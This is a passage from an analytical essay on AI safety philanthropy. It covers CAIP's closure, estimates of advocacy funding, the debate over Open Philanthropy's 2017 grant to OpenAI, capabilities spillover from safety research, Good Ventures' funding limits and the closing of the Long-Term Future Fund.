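But a rubric can be useful even if it doesn't measure results accurately. Each evaluator could use it to record separately how much good a project might do, how likely it is to do harm, and what that harm would be. The LTFF combined all of these into a single score. With separate records, funders could tell a rejected group whether it needed a better plan or a more careful lobbyist. They could also check later whether the projects they had feared did any damage when someone else funded them. Keeping these records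 wouldn't take much time, so Bergal's point about the fund's limited hours is a weaker objection to them than to a full risk analysis.

Grantmakers still seem to depend on personal judgment. *What's wrong with grantmaking* (2026) lists questions for evaluating proposals, including what an applicant's references look like and how strongly former colleagues endorse the applicant. References can reveal whether someone is careless with policymakers, but they also favour people the funder's friends already know.

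### What went wrong at CAIP

Tristan Williams, a former research fellow at CAIP, wrote an account of its closure in 2025 that was more critical of CAIP than Green-Lowe's. Williams had first assumed that funders broadly opposed advocacy, but after talking to people who knew the funders, put more of the blame on CAIP for hiring too quickly and putting people in jobs that didn't suit them. Its staff also disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early.

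Williams accepted that advocacy needs a higher bar than research. A failed research project usually just wastes money, while a failed campaign can divide the parties or lock in a bad law. Congress completely repeals a law less than once per two-year term on average, so a mistake could last for decades. The risk of lasting harm is a better argument for caution than the frequency of failure, because even a rare harm can outweigh the benefits if it is large and permanent. Williams suggested that bills could include an expiry date, which would limit the damage.

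Williams still thought that funders had set the bar too high, and reported that nobody consulted for the account had called CAIP harmful overall. That is some evidence in CAIP's favour, since several of those people knew the funders well. But they were talking to a former employee who was writing in defence of advocacy, and they may not have included anyone CAIP had annoyed.

The account also has some evidence on whether CAIP crowded out other advocates. Congressman Bill Foster visited a CAIP event in February 2025, where students demonstrated dangerous uses of AI, and later went to other groups' events. Williams inferred that one group's meetings can increase interest in the next group's. This reasonably answers the idea that policymakers have time for only one AI safety group, but Bergal's concern was about advocates who never start because another group is already active. A few months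 after CAIP closed, Williams knew of no other advocacy group developing a comparably ambitious bill, but that was too soon to show whether CAIP had been discouraging anyone.

### How much advocacy there is

Green-Lowe estimated that AI governance in the United States had three researchers for every advocate, and Williams thought five was more realistic. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) puts the ratio for US AI safety at about 3.6. These are rough estimates by people who wanted more advocates, and they use different definitions, so they can't show a trend, but none suggests that advocates have caught up.

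Advocacy's share of the money is smaller than the ratio of researchers to advocates would suggest, partly because the total includes technical research, which costs far more than policy papers. Williams found that less than 2% of publicly listed AI safety grants went to direct advocacy. Funders often keep such grants private, and after allowing for that, Williams was 90% confident that the true share was between 1% and 15%. Someone familiar with the field suggested 2.5%, which would be about $20 million of an estimated $800 million a year.

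Neither figure shows that funders give too little. If Bergal was right that the field had few good requests, extra lobbyists in 2022 would have had little to ask for. That argument was weaker by 2025, when CAIP had a complete draft bill and still couldn't raise money. The downside of leaving policymakers to others is also easier to see now. Industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission in 2023 as civil society groups, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*.

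### Signs of partisanship in 2026

By 2026 both sides of the AI regulation debate were funding election campaigns, which Moss had thought more likely than policy work to make the issue partisan. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* describes pro-AI-safety political action committees, which raise money to influence elections. One donor told Transformer that he mainly wanted to counter the AI industry's political spending, especially by a committee linked to OpenAI and the venture capital firm a16z.

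The conflict between the AI industry and its critics doesn't have to become one between Democrats and Republicans. CAIP had tried to prevent such a split by meeting offices from both parties and by rewriting its bill in 2025 to rely less on government officials, which it hoped would appeal to Republicans. Funders can also affect the partisan balance. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had declined to fund some right-of-center AI policy work. If AI safety does become partisan, it will be hard to say how much advocacy grants are to blame, because the industry's spending would have brought AI into elections anyway.

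## Whether grants speed up AI or damage reputations

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years to OpenAI, its largest grant until then for reducing the risks of AI. OpenAI was a young nonprofit at the time and worked mostly on making AI more capable. If that work brought dangerous systems closer, the grant may have increased the risks it was meant to reduce.

### The grant to OpenAI

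OpenAI first asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership instead, in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant depended more on this influence than on what the money would buy. It expected that if AI transformed society within 20 years, OpenAI would matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

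The public write-up contains no estimate of how much the grant might speed up AI. Open Philanthropy expected general support for OpenAI to be beneficial even without the partnership. Before any renewal, it planned to ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, and whether OpenAI was "a significant positive force" for reducing risk. The second question could cover whether OpenAI was speeding up AI, though not explicitly.

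Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky later left OpenAI's board, citing a potential conflict of interest, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, helped to found Anthropic. In November 2023 the board fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats.

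In 2024 a critic on LessWrong argued that the grant had been a bad decision even on what people knew in 2017. According to the critic, OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its functional expenses. Its total spending was therefore about $32 million, and the grant's $10 million a year was equal to nearly a third of that. That much money could well have increased OpenAI's research, unless other donors would have given it anyway. The critic also thought that Open Philanthropy's support had encouraged people to work at OpenAI and helped it look safer than it was.

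Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thought this was far from showing that the grant was obviously a mistake. When the board fired Altman, traders on prediction markets thought there was a real chance he would not return, and if he hadn't, few critics would have called the board seat useless. Another commenter said that if the mistake had been obvious in 2017, people should have been saying so then, but added that, as a newcomer at the time, they would have kept quiet and assumed that more experienced people had good reasons.

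An earlier defender had called the grant quite likely the best Open Philanthropy ever made, because it bought influence cheaply. This defender thought the money mattered much less than the people, and guessed that staff with longtermist motives had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, though the grant was not the reason most of them were at OpenAI. If the guess is right, even a small share of the responsibility would mean the grant did a lot of harm.

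In the same discussion, people weighed the grant using numbers that nobody had evidence for. One commenter imagined that it had made AI progress 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, and said this would be an excellent trade, but then admitted that the real speed-up was probably far larger. A critic replied that a speed-up of 0.1% might outweigh the 5% gain in focus, but was unsure enough that a decent argument could change their mind.

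Some people saw OpenAI's 2023 promise to spend 20% of its computing power on alignment over four years as evidence that the grant had worked. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. One commenter noted that the computing power used to train AI models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's grew at that rate for four years, it would reach about 311 times its 2023 level, and a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 0.1% of the 2027 total.

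Karnofsky defended the grant in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and that this is bad, but he did not accept that OpenAI had been a negative force overall. The transcript is garbled where he rates the grant, but he seems to have meant that it was one of Open Philanthropy's better ones. He added that much of the grant's purpose had been to let Open Philanthropy take part in OpenAI's early decisions, not just to help OpenAI grow.

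The board seat was a real benefit, even though the board's attempt to use its influence failed. The lack of even a rough estimate of the speed-up is harder to defend, because without one Open Philanthropy could not tell how much influence it needed to make the grant worthwhile.

### Many grants and one shared mistake

In 2023 a reader on LessWrong wrote that they would have given the LTFF $300,000 to $400,000 that day if they hadn't feared that AI safety was "a front" for advancing AI capabilities. Linch Zhang, speaking personally, answered that nobody could honestly promise that a donation would do good. Zhang doubted that any action meant to improve the long-run future had more than about a 60% or 70% chance of doing so, but warned readers not to rely on the exact numbers.

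Zhang compared a funder's grants to flips of a coin that is slightly more likely to land heads, where heads adds one unit of good and tails adds one unit of harm. If a funder makes 100 grants, each with a 60% chance of heads, the expected total is 60 − 40 = 20 units of good. If the flips are also independent, the total has about a 97% chance of being positive, so the funder can be fairly confident that the grants do more good than harm overall while being unsure about each one.

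Making many grants protects a funder less in practice, because some grants matter far more than others. A single grant that did 30 units of harm would usually cancel the gains from the other 99. A funder may also make too few important grants for good and bad results to average out. Grants also tend to go wrong together, because many of them rest on the same beliefs about AI.

Suppose, for example, that all 100 grants rely on the belief that training more safety researchers helps safety more than it helps AI companies, and that this belief has a two-in-three chance of being right. If it is right, each grant has a 75% chance of doing good, and if it is wrong, each has a 30% chance. Each grant on its own therefore has a 60% chance of doing good. But the grants' combined effect will almost certainly be good if the belief is right and bad if it is wrong. So the grants together have about a 67%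 chance of doing good, and adding a thousand more of the same kind would not raise it.

Zhang guessed that the correlation between grants was high but not close to complete, and that one or a few grants might well account for most of the result. Correlated grants can still be worth making, since a 60% chance of good against a 40% chance of equal harm has a positive expected value. But checking applications one at a time won't protect a funder from a mistaken belief that applies to all of them.

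### Where the spillover came from

Zhang thought that longtermists and people close to them had very likely caused some of the worst capabilities spillover of the previous decade. But most of Zhang's examples didn't involve safety research. For example, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were worried about AI safety when they founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI lab, and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced them to their first funder, Peter Thiel.

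Another LTFF manager made the same point more strongly, arguing that when people from the AI safety community had advanced AI capabilities, they had nearly always been trying to. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, for instance, was not a by-product of alignment research. The manager guessed that research aimed at a goal is perhaps ten times as productive as research that helps with it by accident. On that guess, $1 million of safety research advances capabilities about as much as $100,000 of capabilities research, a very small sum compared with what AI companies spend.

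This manager had evaluated more of the fund's recent AI safety applications than anyone else, and so had some reason to defend them. But worries like the reader's were mainly why the manager had turned down a job at Anthropic and hesitated to join ARC Evals, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

Both managers named one possible exception, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Safety researchers wanted models that do what people intend, but such models are also much easier to sell. The second manager thought the people who used RLHF to make language models commercially viable "did not do a good thing", but was unsure exactly what had happened and how much the safety community had contributed. Companies might have developed the method anyway. Zhang had similar,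 milder worries about Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles.

The tenfold guess fits RLHF poorly because RLHF's commercial value was hardly accidental. The same improvement made models both more obedient and more useful. A funder worried about spillover would therefore learn more by asking whether a company would pay for a result than by asking what the researcher intends.

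Safety research can also speed up AI without producing anything a company can sell. Another participant in the discussion suggested that a company with better safety methods might feel able to build more powerful systems sooner. Better methods might also prevent a minor accident that would have led governments to act. This person still favoured funding alignment research, because capabilities would almost certainly outpace safety if nobody worked on safety.

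Turning researchers down can cause spillover too. The second manager knew of people who were interviewing for Anthropic's capabilities teams because they wanted secure work that seemed close to safety. The manager suspected that a good fraction of the researchers the LTFF couldn't afford to fund would be less likely to join such a company if they had a grant. Zhang agreed that this was the case while money was short, but expected it to change if the fund could lower its bar for grants. The fund would then pay for more people to learn AI research skills, and some of them would probably use those skills to make AI more powerful.

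Oliver Habryka was more worried than either of them. He found it plausible that AI companies had captured much of the AI safety field and that the billions of dollars people made from AI had distorted their views of its risks, though he didn't think the field was a front. Such distortion would be the kind of shared mistake described in Zhang's model. Zhang couldn't say which of the LTFF's grants had done the most harm, because the fund had not tracked harmful grants well.

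### What the calls for proposals ask

Open Philanthropy's large call for technical research in 2025 didn't make applicants address spillover in general. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas, and Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) gives detailed criteria for each. ("TAIS" is technical AI safety, and an RFP is a request for proposals.)

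The closest thing to a spillover test is in the area on "externalizing reasoning", which means getting models to do more of their thinking in readable text. Proposals there had to go beyond what companies already had a commercial reason to do. This requirement would screen out some work that companies would do anyway, but it doesn't test whether the new work would make AI more powerful.

Elsewhere in its criteria, Open Philanthropy sometimes favors better performance. The description of research on methods that use a model's internal workings mentions that strong versions could improve a model's abilities after training. For research on new ways to align superintelligent AI, Open Philanthropy preferred ideas that might use computing power as efficiently as current methods. This preference makes sense because companies may refuse to adopt a safe design that costs much more, but a safe design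 that is also cheap is a better product.

By contrast, *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI Governance and Policy RFP* lists "project risks" among its criteria. Spillover would have been more relevant to the technical call, and grantmakers may have considered it there privately. *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call from their successors at Coefficient Giving for people to found AI safety organisations, doesn't mention spillover on its opening page either, though a short invitation to founders is an unlikely place to discuss it.

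### Harm to the field and harm to the funder

A scandal can damage the whole field of AI safety, or it can mainly hurt one funder or its host charity. If only one funder is at risk, another may be able to make the grant instead.

Funders don't always say what they mean by a "risky" grant, as a 2019 dispute about the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) showed. EA Funds had defined it as one that might achieve little or nothing. A fund manager thought this didn't explain how donors and the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), used the word. The grant they most often called risky had gone to one individual. The people the manager had talked to didn't think it could do much harm, but objected that the fund seemed to be giving money to its friends.

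The manager also noted that nobody had called grants for recruitment and training risky, although their results varied more than those of most grants. The manager thought people were really worried about "risk of abuse" and the bad publicity it would bring. The donor who had raised the question preferred to call it bias, being more concerned that managers would unconsciously favour people they knew. Either way, the problem lay in how the fund chose its grantees, and refusing one awkward grant would have done little to fix it.

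Zhang reported in 2023 that legal or public relations concerns had blocked a few grants that Zhang liked. For the most promising of these, someone at the LTFF tried to introduce the applicant to other funders. The managers evidently didn't think these projects would hurt the field. The next donor also learns more from such a referral than from a bare rejection, which reduces adverse selection.

### What Good Ventures would not fund

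Referrals work less well when one donor supplies most of the money. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding several small areas, which together made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and to stop expanding into new ones. For example, it declined to fund research on whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. Many readers assumed Dustin Moskovitz was protecting his reputation.

Moskovitz answered them and called "PR risk" too narrow an explanation. He said controversial grants also used up his energy, attention and political influence, which were more limited than his money. He thought some of the harm fell on the wider field too. Research on AI minds, for example, might lead people to think that worries about AI safety depend on machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. He did not object to the research itself and hoped other donors would pay for it.

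One reader suggested that Good Ventures could give a large sum to an independent organisation and let it make the controversial grants. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team told him the public would still hold him responsible. He gave an example from San Francisco, where a group that he and Tuna had funded in 2019 for unrelated work later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Many people in the city blamed the couple for backing Boudin, although Moskovitz hadn't voted for him, and a public statement changed few minds.

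Habryka thought that these decisions would damage the field. He argued that unusual research had attracted some of its best people, along with other large donors such as Jaan Tallinn. He also expected people to avoid subjects that might upset Good Ventures. Habryka had a stake in this, because Open Philanthropy had stopped funding most of the programmes at Lightcone, the organisation he runs. Another commenter noticed that recent bad press had mostly concerned areas that Good Ventures still funded, such as AI risk. If so, leaving the small areas would do little to protect the field's reputation, though it might still save Moskovitz time and worry.

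Later that year, people also argued about AI policy, because Good Ventures was reluctant to fund some right-of-center advocacy. Muehlhauser described its limits as fuzzy and likely to change, and said that Good Ventures still funded many groups that worked with Republicans. He thought the limits should hardly affect what applicants did, because other donors had millions of dollars available for such work, perhaps tens of millions, and his team had found only a few good projects in years of looking.

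Habryka replied that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced, so its preferences would discourage people from starting conservative groups. Muehlhauser denied the 95% figure, especially for his own team, and pointed to a large project with other donors. Habryka estimated that those donors gave the project about $20 million a year, compared with roughly $600 million from Good Ventures. Even if all $20 million counted as money Open Philanthropy influenced, the other donors' share would be only about 3%.

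But the $600 million covered every cause, including global health, so it is weak evidence of whether a conservative AI policy group could find money. Habryka accepted that Good Ventures' share might be much lower in AI governance. His better point was that a founder who had to rely on other donors was less likely to get funded, even if the money existed. Good Ventures had historically approved nearly everything that Open Philanthropy recommended, while the other donors, by Habryka's account, turned most of it down.

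Limits like these can make AI safety look more partisan, so a donor may protect its own reputation while somewhat damaging everyone else's. In October 2025 Good Ventures became open to funding a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work, and to funding research on AI minds, but it would decide case by case.

### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

CEA's legal and reputational worries also contributed to the LTFF's closure in 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says that many of the most exciting grants were the most awkward for CEA. Some were legally complicated because they went to individuals or for-profit companies, or paid for work close to policy advocacy. Others put the reputation of CEA or of effective altruism at risk. Over time, the manager who wrote the piece began to consider only what CEA could comfortably handle.

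The manager called this caution "a reasonable trade for CEA to make" but did not want to keep making it. The caution was only one of several reasons for closing. The managers wanted to do other work, and many more funders were now making similar grants. The author also doubted that full-time grantmaking gives people the deep knowledge they need to spot neglected ideas, and thought a new team should earn its own reputation under a new name.

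About $0.9 million of the remaining money went to start the Transformative AI Fund, which CEA also hosts. The new fund can still make the kinds of grants that had caused trouble, and CEA was working on ways to handle them more easily. The other roughly $2.8 million was for existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, which Habryka had started. LTFF managers kept the final say over that money.

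Lightcone Commons can pay individuals, companies and 501(c)(4) groups. Moskovitz is among its donors, and under the S-process a donor who dislikes a project can decline to fund it without preventing others from doing so. This handles one donor's limits better than a single fund can, although the Boudin episode suggests the public may not notice who paid for what.

Lightcone waived its usual 5% fee on the LTFF's money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. One reader welcomed this but pointed out that much of the money would probably still go to friends and former colleagues of the people handing it out. Donors had complained of the same thing in 2019.
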